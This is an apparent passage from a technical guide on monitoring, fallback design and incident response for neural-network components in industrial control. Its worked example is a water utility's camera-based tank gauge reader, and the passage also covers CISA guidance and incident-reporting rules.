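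### Requiring two monitors to agree

The utility could raise an alarm only when an activation monitor and the flow balance both indicate a problem on the same day. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm per station per day and catches 90% of attacks. If their errors are independent, requiring both lowers the false alarm rate to 0.01% of station-days and the detection rate to 81% of attacks.

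Real monitors share some causes of error. A power dip can disturb the camera and the flow meter at once, and an intruder on the edge device may be able to falsify the inputs to both monitors. In the last two columns of the table, a fifth of each monitor's false alarms and half of its missed attacks come from a cause that affects both, and the other errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms a year, independent | Attacks caught, independent | False alarms a year, shared causes | Attacks caught, shared causes |
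|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 730 | 90% | 730 | 90% |
| Both must agree | 7 | 81% | 151 | 85% |
| Either is enough | 1,450 | 99% | 1,310 | 95% |

Because the monitors' errors have shared causes, requiring both to agree leaves about 20 times as many false alarms as the independent calculation suggests. Both monitors also miss 5% of attacks, instead of 1%. The utility can estimate how often their false alarms overlap by counting the days in ordered normal data when both raise one, but it needs staged attacks to estimate how often both miss an attack.

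The averages also hide faults that some monitors miss entirely. For example, change-point detection can't detect frozen sensors, so a rule that requires it to agree with PCA would miss all of them. Requiring agreement makes sense only when each monitor can detect the problem on its own. A hash mismatch should always raise an alarm without confirmation from a second monitor.

### Separate thresholds for logging, investigation and fallback

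A single threshold can't suit every response, because storing a record costs almost nothing and an engineer's hour costs a good deal.

The logging threshold should be low, because no one has to read the logs as they arrive. Each station can record every flag, about 890 a day at TERMon's rate. At 100 bytes per flag, the whole fleet produces about 18 megabytes a day. Engineers can use the logs to find out when a problem began and to improve the other thresholds.

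The investigation threshold should keep false alarms within the alarm budget. For the gauge readers, four flags among six images taken ten minutes apart is a reasonable starting point, if a test on data in time order shows fewer than two false alarms a day in total. Any hash mismatch should also lead to an investigation.

Automatic fallback means switching from the learned component to a simpler controller or another sensor without waiting for a person. CISA advises owners to set thresholds for this, for example when the AI system's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. It is tempting to reserve fallback for the strongest evidence, but the right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If an unnecessary fallback costs F and a missed failure costs M, fallback is worthwhile when the probability of a real failure exceeds

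F/(F + M)

Suppose a missed failure would cost the utility $200,000, while switching to the pressure sensor for a few hours might cost $100. Switching is then worthwhile if the probability of a real failure exceeds 0.05%. An alarm with a one-in-690 chance of being real (about 0.14%) meets that threshold, so the station can switch as soon as it raises the alarm. If fallback meant stopping a production line at a cost of $20,000, the probability would have to exceed 9%, and the plant would first need agreement between monitors or a clear physical contradiction.

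These calculations assume that the fallback is trustworthy. An intruder who can tamper with the pressure sensor could deliberately set off a camera alarm to make the station rely on that sensor. Frequent switching also wears out equipment and frustrates operators, so the utility should include both effects in F.

Some evidence justifies fallback without an estimate of probability. If the pressure sensor shows less than 1.2 metres for a full minute while the camera reports more than 1.5 metres, the tank may be draining with the pump off. Normal differences between the two sensors have a standard deviation of about 11 millimetres, so noise won't produce a 30-centimetre gap. A failed pressure sensor could produce one, and the station would then run the pump unnecessarily until a high-level switch stopped it.

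A system that controls a faster process has less room for error at this threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, a train camera that processes 20 images a second would raise a false alarm about every five seconds. The train can't brake for each one or wait ten minutes for more evidence. Such a system needs a much lower false-positive rate per image, or a second sensor that can confirm an obstacle within a fraction of a second.

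## Deciding where the monitors run

A threshold is useful only if the monitor's evidence is genuine. An intruder who controls the computer that runs a monitor can make the monitor report normal values. A monitor on a separate computer is safer from that intruder, but it has access to less of the model and usually responds more slowly.

### Five places to run a monitor

| Position | Visible signals | Response time | Main cost | If the device is compromised | If the link to the centre fails |
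|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip | Outputs of every layer | Under a microsecond once it has its measurements | Chip area | Works unless the intruder can change its settings or inputs | Works, but needs a local alarm |
| Protected part of the device | Model hash, signed outputs | Milliseconds to about a second | Secure memory, time to sign | Works if the protected code is sound | Works, but the centre can't check the results |
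| Ordinary device software | Images, layer outputs, readings | Milliseconds, longer under heavy load | Processor time shared with the model | The intruder can falsify everything | Works |
| Site gateway | Network messages, separately wired meters | Seconds to minutes | One more computer per station | Works | Works and stores its reports |
| Central service | Summaries from all stations, weather, maintenance records | Minutes to days | Data link, servers, staff | Receives false reports from that device | Can't monitor that station |

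A monitor in the chip is closest to the network's arithmetic. Sateesan and Dushku's decision circuit takes about 15 nanoseconds. It sends its alarm to the processor and, through a separate pin, to an external safety controller, so the alarm can get out even when the processor is busy. Heavy load can delay a software monitor, and an intruder can switch it off. But no chip monitor can verify the reported water level, because a replayed image of a full tank produces normal activations.

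The protected part of a device suits small, exact jobs such as attestation, but it rarely has enough memory for a large detector. Ordinary software can use more memory and is easy to change, so it suits monitoring for drift and hardware faults. However, its results are unreliable after an attacker breaks in.

A gateway is a small computer between the station's equipment and the outside network. It has no access to the neural network's internals, but it can read instruments that the edge device doesn't control. Only the central service can compare stations, but it also creates a new target. CISA warns that an attacker can use centralised operational data to plan more precise physical damage.

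### Which single compromise could change both?

For each monitor, the utility should ask which single compromise could change both the component and the monitor's evidence about it. The answer depends on the threat, so a monitor that is independent of one cause of failure can still be completely exposed to another.

Sateesan and Dushku's monitor gets its measurements from software on the model's own processor. These measurements give independent evidence of a flipped bit in the weights, which doesn't affect that software, but not of an intruder who controls the processor and could falsify them. Taking the measurements in hardware would close this gap, as long as the intruder can't change the thresholds either. If software can write to the registers that hold the thresholds, the intruder could widen every accepted range. Sateesan and Dushku list protecting the thresholds as future work.

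A central service that relies on device logs has the same weakness, because an intruder who alters the model can also write normal-looking logs. Signing protects the logs in transit, but a compromised device can sign false ones. The service therefore needs at least one stream of data that doesn't pass through the edge device. The monitoring server should also be separate from the server that distributes updates. Otherwise, one break-in could change the models at all 200 stations and hide the changes.

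Two sensors on one power supply can fail together even without an attack. Some controllers keep the last valid value when an input fails, so if the camera and the pressure sensor both lose power when the tank level is 2.8 metres, the two stored values will still agree while the tank drains. Separate batteries reduce this risk, and the PLC should discard any value more than a few seconds old.

The PLC needs a trustworthy way to tell how old a reading is. If it relies on timestamps and everything at the station uses one clock, an attacker who stops the clock makes old readings look new. A safer design puts a counter in each message, and the PLC uses its own timer to check that the counter keeps rising. Separate clocks can cause false alarms. If they differ by ten minutes while the level falls by 6 millimetres a minute, the camera and the pressure sensor will appear to disagree by 6 centimetres,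 enough to trigger an alarm at a limit of four standard deviations.

### An architecture for the water utility

On the edge device, the utility runs the checks that need the weights or the inner layers: a hash of the model and its settings every minute, range checks at every inference, and known-answer tests. The protected part of the device signs the hash.

The physical checks run on a gateway at the station. The pressure sensor and flow meters are wired to the PLC, and a signal splitter gives the gateway its own copy of each signal. The gateway also copies the camera's images and the edge device's messages from the station network. It runs the flow balance and CUSUM, and has no permission to send commands to the PLC. The splitter should keep the PLC's signal intact if the gateway fails. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) advises owners to design OT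 on the assumption that an intruder is already inside, and recommends monitoring that adds no new points of failure.

The PLC makes one simple comparison, between the camera and the pressure sensor, so it can act without the gateway. The centre compares stations and replays sample images through a trusted copy of the model.

| Compromised part | What the intruder could falsify | Evidence that remains |
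|---|---|---|
| Edge device | Level readings, range checks, device logs | Wired meters, gateway's copies of the images, signed hash |
| Camera cable | Images at the device and the gateway | Wired meters |
| PLC | Pump control and the PLC's own reports | Wired meters at the gateway |
| Gateway | Balance results, stored images | PLC's comparison, signed hash |
| Model supplier | Readings at every station | Wired meters at every station |
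| Central server | Fleet comparison, central alarm display | Checks and local alarms at each station |

The wired meters appear in most rows, so they should have the most protection. A compromised gateway can't forge the device's signed hash but can withhold it, so the centre must detect when the hash is missing.

### What each station sends

The gateway sends a summary every minute. It contains the lowest, average and highest camera level, the pressure and flow readings, the largest residual, the number of inferences and flags, a counter, and signatures from the device and the gateway. The figures in the table are for compressed images of 100 kilobytes and exclude network overhead.

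| Data | Frequency | Size of each | One station per day | 200 stations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Every minute | 250 bytes | 360 kB | 72 MB |
| Signed hash | Every hour, or at once if it changes | 500 bytes | 12 kB | 2.4 MB |
| Flag records | About 890 a day | 100 bytes | 89 kB | 18 MB |
| Sample images | Every 15 minutes | 100 kB | 9.6 MB | 1.9 GB |
| All images, for comparison | Every second | 100 kB | 8.6 GB | 1.7 TB |

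The first three rows add up to 461 kilobytes a day per station, an average of 43 bits a second. Sending every image in compressed form would take 800,000 bits a second, nearly 19,000 times as much. Uncompressed colour images of 640 by 480 pixels would take about nine times as much as the compressed ones. In a fictional example of a maintenance system, CISA limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth. On a link of one megabit a second, the compressed images alone would use all of that allowance.

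If the link fails, the station continues its local checks, and the gateway stores what it would have sent. Thirty days of summaries, hashes and flags take up 14 megabytes, and the sample images another 288. When the link returns, the gateway sends the newest summary first, then the older records and finally the images. At 100 kilobits a second, the records take about 18 minutes and the images more than six hours. Operators need to know about a draining tank sooner than that, so the station needs a second route for urgent alarms, such as a text message over a different phone network. While the link is down, the centre should show the station as unmonitored rather than normal.

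### The December 2025 guidance on logs and data flow

The December 2025 guidance tells owners to log and monitor the inputs and outputs of AI components, and gives the example of an audit trail that records all of the system's operating data with timestamps. CISA also advises logging the AI system under its own identity, separate from any machine or user identity. At a water station, an investigator could then see whether the PLC started the pump because of the neural network's reading or because a technician typed in a level.

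Logging every input from a camera means keeping every image. The gateway can store a week of images in 60 gigabytes and include a 32-byte hash of each minute's images in the summary it sends to the centre. If someone later alters a stored image, the hash for that minute will no longer match the one at the centre. This check works only for images from before the gateway was compromised, but those may be the ones an investigator needs.

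The known good state comes from the baseline record. The utility should keep a copy of the approved model, settings and monitor thresholds away from the stations, so that an intruder at a station can't edit it. The 2026 zero-trust guidance recommends that owners regularly test their backups on development systems, or at least check the files' hashes.

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which OT pushes out the features or summaries an AI system needs, and no outside system has permanent access to OT. Where data crosses into a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and an audited staging buffer, a server that holds the data between the two networks. A leak detector on the office network can then use the water levels without opening a route to the pumps.

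One-way transfer conflicts with remote attestation because the central server has to send each device a fresh challenge. A reasonable compromise is for the station to open the connection once an hour and receive the challenge in the reply. If the utility installs a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, no reply can arrive. The gateway must then create the challenges, and the central server has to trust the gateway to ensure that the answers are fresh. The station also gets no confirmation that its summaries arrived, so it should send each one twice.

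### What the 2026 zero-trust guidance changes

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user or device is trusted just for being inside a network. The April 2026 guidance from CISA, three US government departments and the FBI adapts this approach to OT. The guidance is mainly for government bodies, but any owner can use it. Much of it matches the December guidance, and it clarifies several of the utility's choices.

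Messages need authentication even inside a station, so the PLC shouldn't accept a level reading just because it arrived on the local network. Signatures take priority over encryption because they prevent forgery, and because an expired certificate won't stop the plant if the messages are still readable. The guidance still requires encryption where data enters or leaves the control network, which includes the phone link from each station to the centre.

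Each zone of the network should be able to run on its own, so the station can't rely on the centre for any check that keeps water in the tank. Logs should leave the OT network in a way that gives the log server no control over that network. The monitors may also need their own network to keep their traffic separate from control messages. For a small station with one switch, a separate cable from the gateway to the modem may be enough.

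Zero trust verifies who sent a message. An approved device with a backdoored model can still send a correctly signed reading of 2.8 metres from a tank that holds 1.2, so the physical checks remain necessary.

In October, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published its own guidance on zero trust for OT. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the guidance is mainly for national security and defence systems but also addresses people who protect other critical infrastructure, and the announcement set no deadline. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA is concerned about attackers using AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster. An earlier Department of War document covers the department's own OT, including its water treatment plants. A town's utility can treat both documents as advice, but one that supplies a military base may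 find some of the guidance in its contracts.

### Equipment that nobody can modify

Some stations have controllers too old to run a monitor, and others have a warranty that forbids added software. CISA notes that the application and operating system in embedded OT are often so closely tied that the owner can't install anything. Where a device does provide some basic information, CISA suggests watching for new processes, configuration changes, and changes in processor or memory use, all of which should be rare on such a device.

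Passive network monitoring requires no changes to the old equipment, and it is safer than active scanning, which can knock an old device offline. The monitor gets a copy of the traffic from either a SPAN port, which is a setting on a switch, or a network tap, which is a separate device attached to a cable. Old protocols usually have no encryption, which is bad for security but lets the monitor read every level and pump command. If the gauge reader sends one message a second and the monitor counts 120 a minute, a second sender is probably impersonating it. The monitor can't see signals that travel over dedicated wires, and it can't recognise a false level that arrives on time from the right device.

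An added gateway can sign and encrypt messages on behalf of an old controller. This protects the messages only once they reach the gateway, so the cable between the controller and the gateway remains exposed. The gateway will also sign any false value it receives, and one that blocks suspicious messages could stop a pump by mistake. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, a speaker from the security company Ping Identity recommends running gateways in monitoring-only mode at first and tightening the rules gradually. His company sells products of this kind, but the advice is cautious and easy to act on.

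An independent sensor gives the most direct evidence because it does not depend on the old device or its network. For the tank stations, a pressure sensor is the best first purchase, followed by a network tap. Where no sensor can measure the output, as with a neural network that inspects welds, the tap and regular manual checks have to be enough.

### Updating and testing the monitors

A change to a monitor can hide a fault as effectively as a change to the model, so monitor updates should go through the formal review that CISA's zero-trust guidance recommends for every change to operational technology. The review includes engineering, safety and operational checks, with a full backup immediately before and after the change. The guidance also recommends a staging server in a buffer zone to download security software updates and pass them on, so that the software at the station needs no two-way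 link to its vendor.

The utility should sign model updates and monitor updates with different keys, held by different people. If one key signed both, a thief who stole it could install an altered model together with a monitor that accepts it. The utility should also leave at least two weeks between a model update and a monitor update, because if flags increase after both have changed, an engineer can't tell which change caused the increase. Before a new monitor takes over, it can run beside the old one on the same inputs, and the engineer can investigate any input that only one of them flags.

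Tests should cover the whole path from the measurement to the operator. Once a week, the gateway adds 30 centimetres to a copy of the camera readings and runs the copy through the flow check. An alarm marked as a test should reach the operator's screen within a minute or two. The altered copy must never reach the PLC.

The interval between tests limits how long a broken monitor can go unnoticed. If failures occur at a low rate λ and a test every T days finds them, the monitor is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. With one failure every five years, that is 0.2% for weekly tests and 10% for yearly ones.

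A compromised gateway could pass every weekly test and still ignore real faults. Once a year, a technician should therefore create a real discrepancy without signalling the test to the gateway, for example by holding a picture of a higher water level in front of the camera while the PLC runs from the pressure sensor.

### When a monitor goes silent

A crashed monitor can look the same at the centre as one with nothing to report. The minute summaries solve this because each station has to send one even when all is well. If 1% of the 288,000 daily summaries were lost at random, an alarm set to go off after three missing in a row from the same station would give a false alarm about twice a week. Setting it to five in a row would reduce that to about once a century.

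Links can fail for minutes or hours, so most silence alarms will come from ordinary outages. The centre can mark a station as unmonitored after five missing summaries and notify an engineer after 30 minutes. With the pump off, the level falls by 18 centimetres in that time, which is acceptable for most tanks. The centre can group stations that fall silent at the same time into one notice, but a single silent station still needs an explanation because an intruder may have cut its link.

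A monitor can also keep sending summaries after it has stopped working properly. The inference count should rise by 60 a minute. A healthy station still produces hundreds of false flags a day, so a day with none is a strong sign that the monitor is stuck or someone has widened its ranges. Measurements that repeat exactly from minute to minute are equally suspicious, since even an empty scene has some camera noise.

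The centre can fail too, so each morning it can send a short message to the engineer on duty. If nothing has arrived by nine o'clock, the engineer calls the control room.

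## Responding to an alarm

An engineer who gets an alarm about a gauge reader usually can't tell at first whether the cause is an intruder, a failing memory chip or a dirty lens. Finding out may take a day, but with the pump off, a tank that holds 1.2 metres of water will be empty in 200 minutes. Staff therefore make the process safe first, then preserve the evidence, find the cause, restore the component and monitor it once it is back in service.

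### Making the process safe

Switching everything off is often the wrong way to make a process safe. If the water utility stopped every pump, pressure in the pipes would fall and groundwater could seep in. A train can usually stop safely on open track, but stopping in a smoky tunnel may put passengers in more danger. Engineers should choose the safe state for each system before the model goes into service.

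CISA advises owners to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails, so that critical operations can continue. CI Fortify, a planning programme that CISA launched in May 2026, has a similar goal, which SecurityWeek describes as avoiding a complete shutdown and keeping essential services running.

Owners can plan a bypass only for connections they know about. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Among AI systems operating in industrial plants, 26% could send data or commands back to the control system, and respondents didn't know whether another 26% could.

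### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s so that engineers could use a complex controller without proving it correct. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a monitor switches control to it before the complex one can cause harm. Engineers call this general approach run-time assurance.

A state of the plant is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the plant safe from then on, despite any disturbance the engineers have allowed for. Not every safe state is recoverable. For example, a train travelling at 70 km/h towards an obstacle 50 metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer stop it in time. The monitor therefore leaves the learned controller in charge only if the plant will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, even in the worst case.

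Engineers have to verify only the simple controller, the monitor and the switch between the two controllers, because the design assumes the learned controller may do anything. It also assumes the monitor receives the true state of the plant. At the tank stations, the learned component is a sensor, so a monitor that used its readings could not protect against it. The PLC has to get the level from the pressure sensor instead, and the fallback is the usual pump rule applied to that sensor. A high-level switch wired to the pump's power supply protects against a failure of the PLC or the pressure sensor.

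Michael Hoffman's SANS report recommends additional checks between an AI system and the controller. These checks reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag unusual values and require a person to approve safety-related changes. For the gauge reader, the PLC could reject any reading more than 20 centimetres from the previous minute's average, and switch to the pressure sensor after five rejections in a row. This would catch a sudden jump within seconds but miss a false reading that creeps upwards, so the PLC still needs to compare the gauge reader with the pressure sensor.

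### How much margin the fallback needs

The plant keeps moving while the monitor decides and the equipment responds. Suppose the tank overflows at level H, the level can rise at a rate v, detection takes t₁ and switching takes t₂. The level can rise by v(t₁ + t₂) before the pump stops, so the response must begin no higher than

L = H − v(t₁ + t₂) − e

where e allows for measurement error.

One of the utility's larger pumps delivers 1 cubic metre a minute into a tank of 50 square metres. At night, when the town draws almost nothing, the level rises by 2 centimetres a minute. If detection and switching together take 20 minutes, the water rises 40 centimetres. The tank overflows at 4 metres, so the fallback must start at 3.6 metres or lower. Allowing 4 centimetres for error in the pressure sensor lowers that limit to 3.56 metres.

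The pump normally stops at 3.5 metres, which leaves only 6 centimetres to spare. If the response took 30 minutes, the limit would be 3.36 metres and the fallback would interrupt every normal fill. The utility would then have to respond faster or stop the pump at a lower level. A PLC that reacts within a minute needs a margin of only 6 centimetres, including the sensor error.

The same calculation applies to the lower limit, using the fastest possible fall. If firefighters draw the level down by 3 centimetres a minute, it falls 60 centimetres during a 20-minute delay.

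### Repeated and deliberate fallback

If the PLC returned to the camera whenever the two sensors agreed, a loose cable could keep switching it back and forth. A stricter condition for returning prevents this. The PLC might leave the camera when the readings differ by 30 centimetres, and return only after they have stayed within 5 centimetres of each other for 24 hours. At a tank station, it is simpler to require an engineer's approval for every return. A vehicle may have to return to its learned controller without human help, so it needs a minimum time in each mode, because rapid switching can make a process unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

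An attacker who has altered the pressure sensor can trigger the fallback by putting tape on the gauge board. Triggering fallbacks at many stations at once could also exhaust the staff. The fallback therefore needs at least as much protection as the component it replaces, and it should be able to run for weeks without staff. An attacker gains little by triggering such a fallback. Staff should still investigate a station that falls back repeatedly, even if each episode looks harmless.

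### Evidence to save before a restart

Restarting the edge device destroys evidence, although it often makes the fault disappear. Once the PLC runs from the pressure sensor, the pump no longer needs the device, so staff can leave it powered on and block its network connections.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Effect of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Model in working memory | Flipped bits, a model swapped after loading | Erases it |
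| Running programs and network connections | An intruder's software | Erases them |
| Model file and settings on disk | A swapped file, an edited conversion from pixels to metres | Usually none, but reinstalling overwrites them |
| Recent images and readings | A blocked view, replayed images, the first wrong reading | Erases any the device hasn't stored |
| Layer outputs and monitor scores | When the trouble began and which part of the network changed | Erases any the device hasn't stored |
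| Device clock beside a trusted clock | The true order of events | May reset the clock |
| Maintenance and update records | Authorised changes, recent visitors | None |

The technician copies the working memory first, because it is the easiest to lose. An intruder who controls the operating system can falsify a copy made through it, so it is better to make the copy through a hardware debugging port if the device has one. The technician then hashes the copy, stores it in two places and records who made it and when.

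An engineer compares the copy with the approved model bit by bit. A single flipped bit suggests a hardware fault, while thousands of changed weights suggest a different model. A dozen flips, all in the high bits of influential weights, would be hard to explain by chance.

A small clock error can make an effect appear before its cause in the log. If the device's clock is four minutes slow, a wrong reading two minutes after an update will appear in the log two minutes before it. Staff should record the clock before they isolate the station, since some stations get the time from the office network. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* gives time synchronisation as an example of a shared service for water utilities to consider when planning isolation. The Australian *CI Fortify* (2025) advises owners to identify their vital systems first and then the points where they can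 cut connections.

### What reloading the model can fix

Reloading the approved model repairs weights that a passing fault corrupted in memory. If the memory chip is failing, the corruption will return.

Reloading the approved model doesn't fix a fouled lens, a loose cable or a gauge board at the wrong height, because the model will receive the same bad images. It doesn't fix drift either, because the approved model no longer fits current conditions. Drift calls for new training data and another acceptance test. Reloading also restores any backdoor that was already in the approved model.

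A compromised update service is more dangerous because the "clean" copy it supplies may come from the intruder. The utility should reload the model from an offline copy and check that copy's hash against a record that the update server can't change. The utility must also close the route the intruder used and replace any stolen keys or passwords, or the intruder can alter the model again.

Recovery can depend on something that isn't available. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* advises operators to look for recovery steps that need a licensing server or a business network. For example, a gauge reader that checks its licence over the internet at start-up may fail to start at an isolated station.

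### One alarm from first flag to return

In this invented example, an older edge device without error-correcting memory develops a fault at night. The pump is off and the true level is 1.60 metres, but the reported level jumps to 2.80 metres and stays there.

| Time | Event or action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 02:13:00 | Range check flags the first wrong reading and logs it | Automatic |
| 02:13:05 | PLC rejects a fifth reading and switches to the pressure sensor | Automatic |
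| 02:14 | Hash check finds a mismatch and raises an alarm in the control room | Automatic |
| 02:17 | Operator checks the pressure reading against the flow meters and calls the duty engineer | Operator |
| 02:30 | Level reaches 1.5 metres and the pump starts | Automatic |
| 02:40 | Engineer forbids a restart, isolates the device and tells the gateway to keep its images | Duty engineer |
| 08:15 | Technician measures the tank by hand and copies the device's memory | Technician |
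| 10:00 | Memory copy differs from the approved model by one bit; the file on disk and all other stations match | Engineer and security officer |
| 11:30 | A memory test fails at the same address, so the engineer orders a replacement | Engineer |
| 14:00 | New device starts reading the gauge without controlling the pump | Engineer |
| Day 8 | Camera readings control the pump again | Operations manager |
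| Day 22 | Extra checks end | Engineer |

The process was safe within five seconds, so nobody had to diagnose the fault at two in the morning. If the engineer had restarted the device at 02:40, the readings would probably have been correct again, and the utility would have kept using a device with failing memory.

By 08:15, the pump had raised the level to 2.88 metres, so the stuck reading of 2.80 was only 8 centimetres too low. A technician who compared only those two numbers might have decided that the camera was working. The hand measurement was more useful as a check on the pressure sensor, which was then controlling the station.

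A single flipped bit doesn't rule out an attack. The repeated failure at the same address is much stronger evidence of a hardware fault, and the engineer could test for repeated failure only after saving the copy of the memory.

### When to trust the component again

Before the gauge reader controls the pump again, the utility should require that:

- the engineer has found and removed the cause, or replaced everything that could contain it
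- the hashes of the model and settings match a record kept away from the station
- the device passes its known-answer tests
- the monitors detect a deliberately injected fault
- the camera and pressure sensor agree by day and by night, over the full range of levels
- someone other than the person who made the repair approves the return

The week-long trial run is only weak evidence that the device is working properly. The tank takes about 14 hours to drain from 3.5 metres to 1.5 and refill, so the trial covers 12 cycles. Even if all 12 go well, the utility can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 22% of cycles would go wrong. The case for returning the device to service therefore rests mainly on knowing the cause.

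If nobody finds the cause, the utility can replace the device, camera and cable and run a much longer trial. It could also keep using the pressure sensor for control and use the camera only as a check. That may be the better choice for any station where the fallback has worked well for months.

For two weeks after the return, an engineer compares the camera with the pressure sensor every day and reviews every flag. The monitors keep their earlier thresholds so that the engineer can compare the new flag rate with the old one.

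### Rehearsing the response

Weekly monitor tests show whether an alarm reaches the control room, but not whether staff can carry out the steps that follow, such as finding the spare device. In a rehearsal, staff carry out the whole response to a harmless fault. To create the fault, they might flip a bit in the model on a spare device connected to a simulated tank, or give one station a wrong reference hash while its PLC runs from the pressure sensor. At a real station, they should start with a half-full tank, leave the high-level switch connected and keep someone beside the pump who can take over.

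An observer records how long each step takes and who makes each decision. The recorded times go into the margin calculation. If staff need 30 minutes for a response the engineers estimated would take 20, the large tank's fallback limit is too high.

WaterISAC recommends testing isolation plans periodically and keeping a printed copy for when the network is down. Rehearsals should include the people who visit the stations. In the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, organisations whose field technicians and operators joined cybersecurity exercises reported readiness 1.7 times higher than the others. Well-prepared organisations may be more likely to invite technicians, so the survey doesn't prove that including them causes the difference.

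### Readiness for manual operation

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argues that US policy on AI security should make operational resilience a central aim. The report cites a SANS finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security...* (2026).

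That figure comes from SANS's 2026 survey of industrial security. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports the same 15% from a sample of 696 practitioners, and Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, also gives it. Zorz reports that 34% could operate manually in part and 40% didn't know, so the other 85% can't all be counted as unable. The 40% is worrying too, because a plant that had rehearsed two days of manual work would know whether it could manage.

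In the SANS Institute's earlier *SANS ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey* (2023), a much higher share, 56%, had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. The two figures don't show a decline, because the 2023 survey would have counted a plan that works for only one shift.

CI Fortify sets a much harder target than 48 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA wants operators to be able to run in isolation for weeks or months, assuming they can't trust their vendors or telephone networks and an intruder is already inside their networks. Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, objects that isolation won't stop that intruder unless the operator also has controls inside its network.

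The utility can estimate how many people it would need to switch the pumps by hand. Each station would need two visits every 14 hours, or about 690 visits a day across 200 stations. At half an hour per visit, including travel, that would take 43 people working eight-hour shifts. A plain timer that runs the pump for 36 minutes in every hour would roughly match the town's average use. If demand were 5% higher than expected, the level would fall by 43 centimetres in a day, so one visit a day would be enough. This estimate ignores daily peaks, but with a cheap fallback like this, a small staff could manage the pumps manually.

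### Reporting and record-keeping duties

CISA's AI guidance is voluntary. The main legal duties depend on the sector, the size of the organisation and where it operates.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Publicly traded companies | Disclose a material incident within four business days of judging it material | In force |
| US defence contract rules | Contractors that handle protected defence information | Report within 72 hours; keep images of affected systems for 90 days | In force |
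| US drinking water rules | Public water systems | Warn customers within 24 hours of an acute health risk | In force |
| US incident-reporting act (CIRCIA) | Critical infrastructure operators, with some exceptions | Report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24; keep records for two years, as proposed | Awaiting final rule |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large operators in energy, water, transport and other sectors | Warn within 24 hours, notify within 72, send a final report a month later | In force through national laws |
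| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Warn within 24 hours of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Reporting since September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Keep logs for at least six months; report serious incidents | From December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure |

The existing securities and defence duties will continue alongside CIRCIA, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* reports that CISA sent CIRCIA's final rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026, and cites CISA's estimate that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. The rule was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). National Law Review's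 *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. The two-year retention period described in Poireault (2026), *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, could still change.

The utility's gateways keep images for only a week, so the duty engineer's order to save them is essential under any of these retention rules.

In the EU, a gauge reader that controls a pump may count as high-risk, because the AI Act covers safety components in water supply. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions, so the supplier may have to report a hardware fault even if nobody attacked the system. The supplier must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

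CIRCIA's 72 hours would run from when the operator reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred. In the example above, the engineer found a single flipped bit at 10:00 and had no reason to report an attack. If the memory copy had contained a different model, the 72 hours would probably have started then. The investigation log should therefore record when the engineer's judgement changed.
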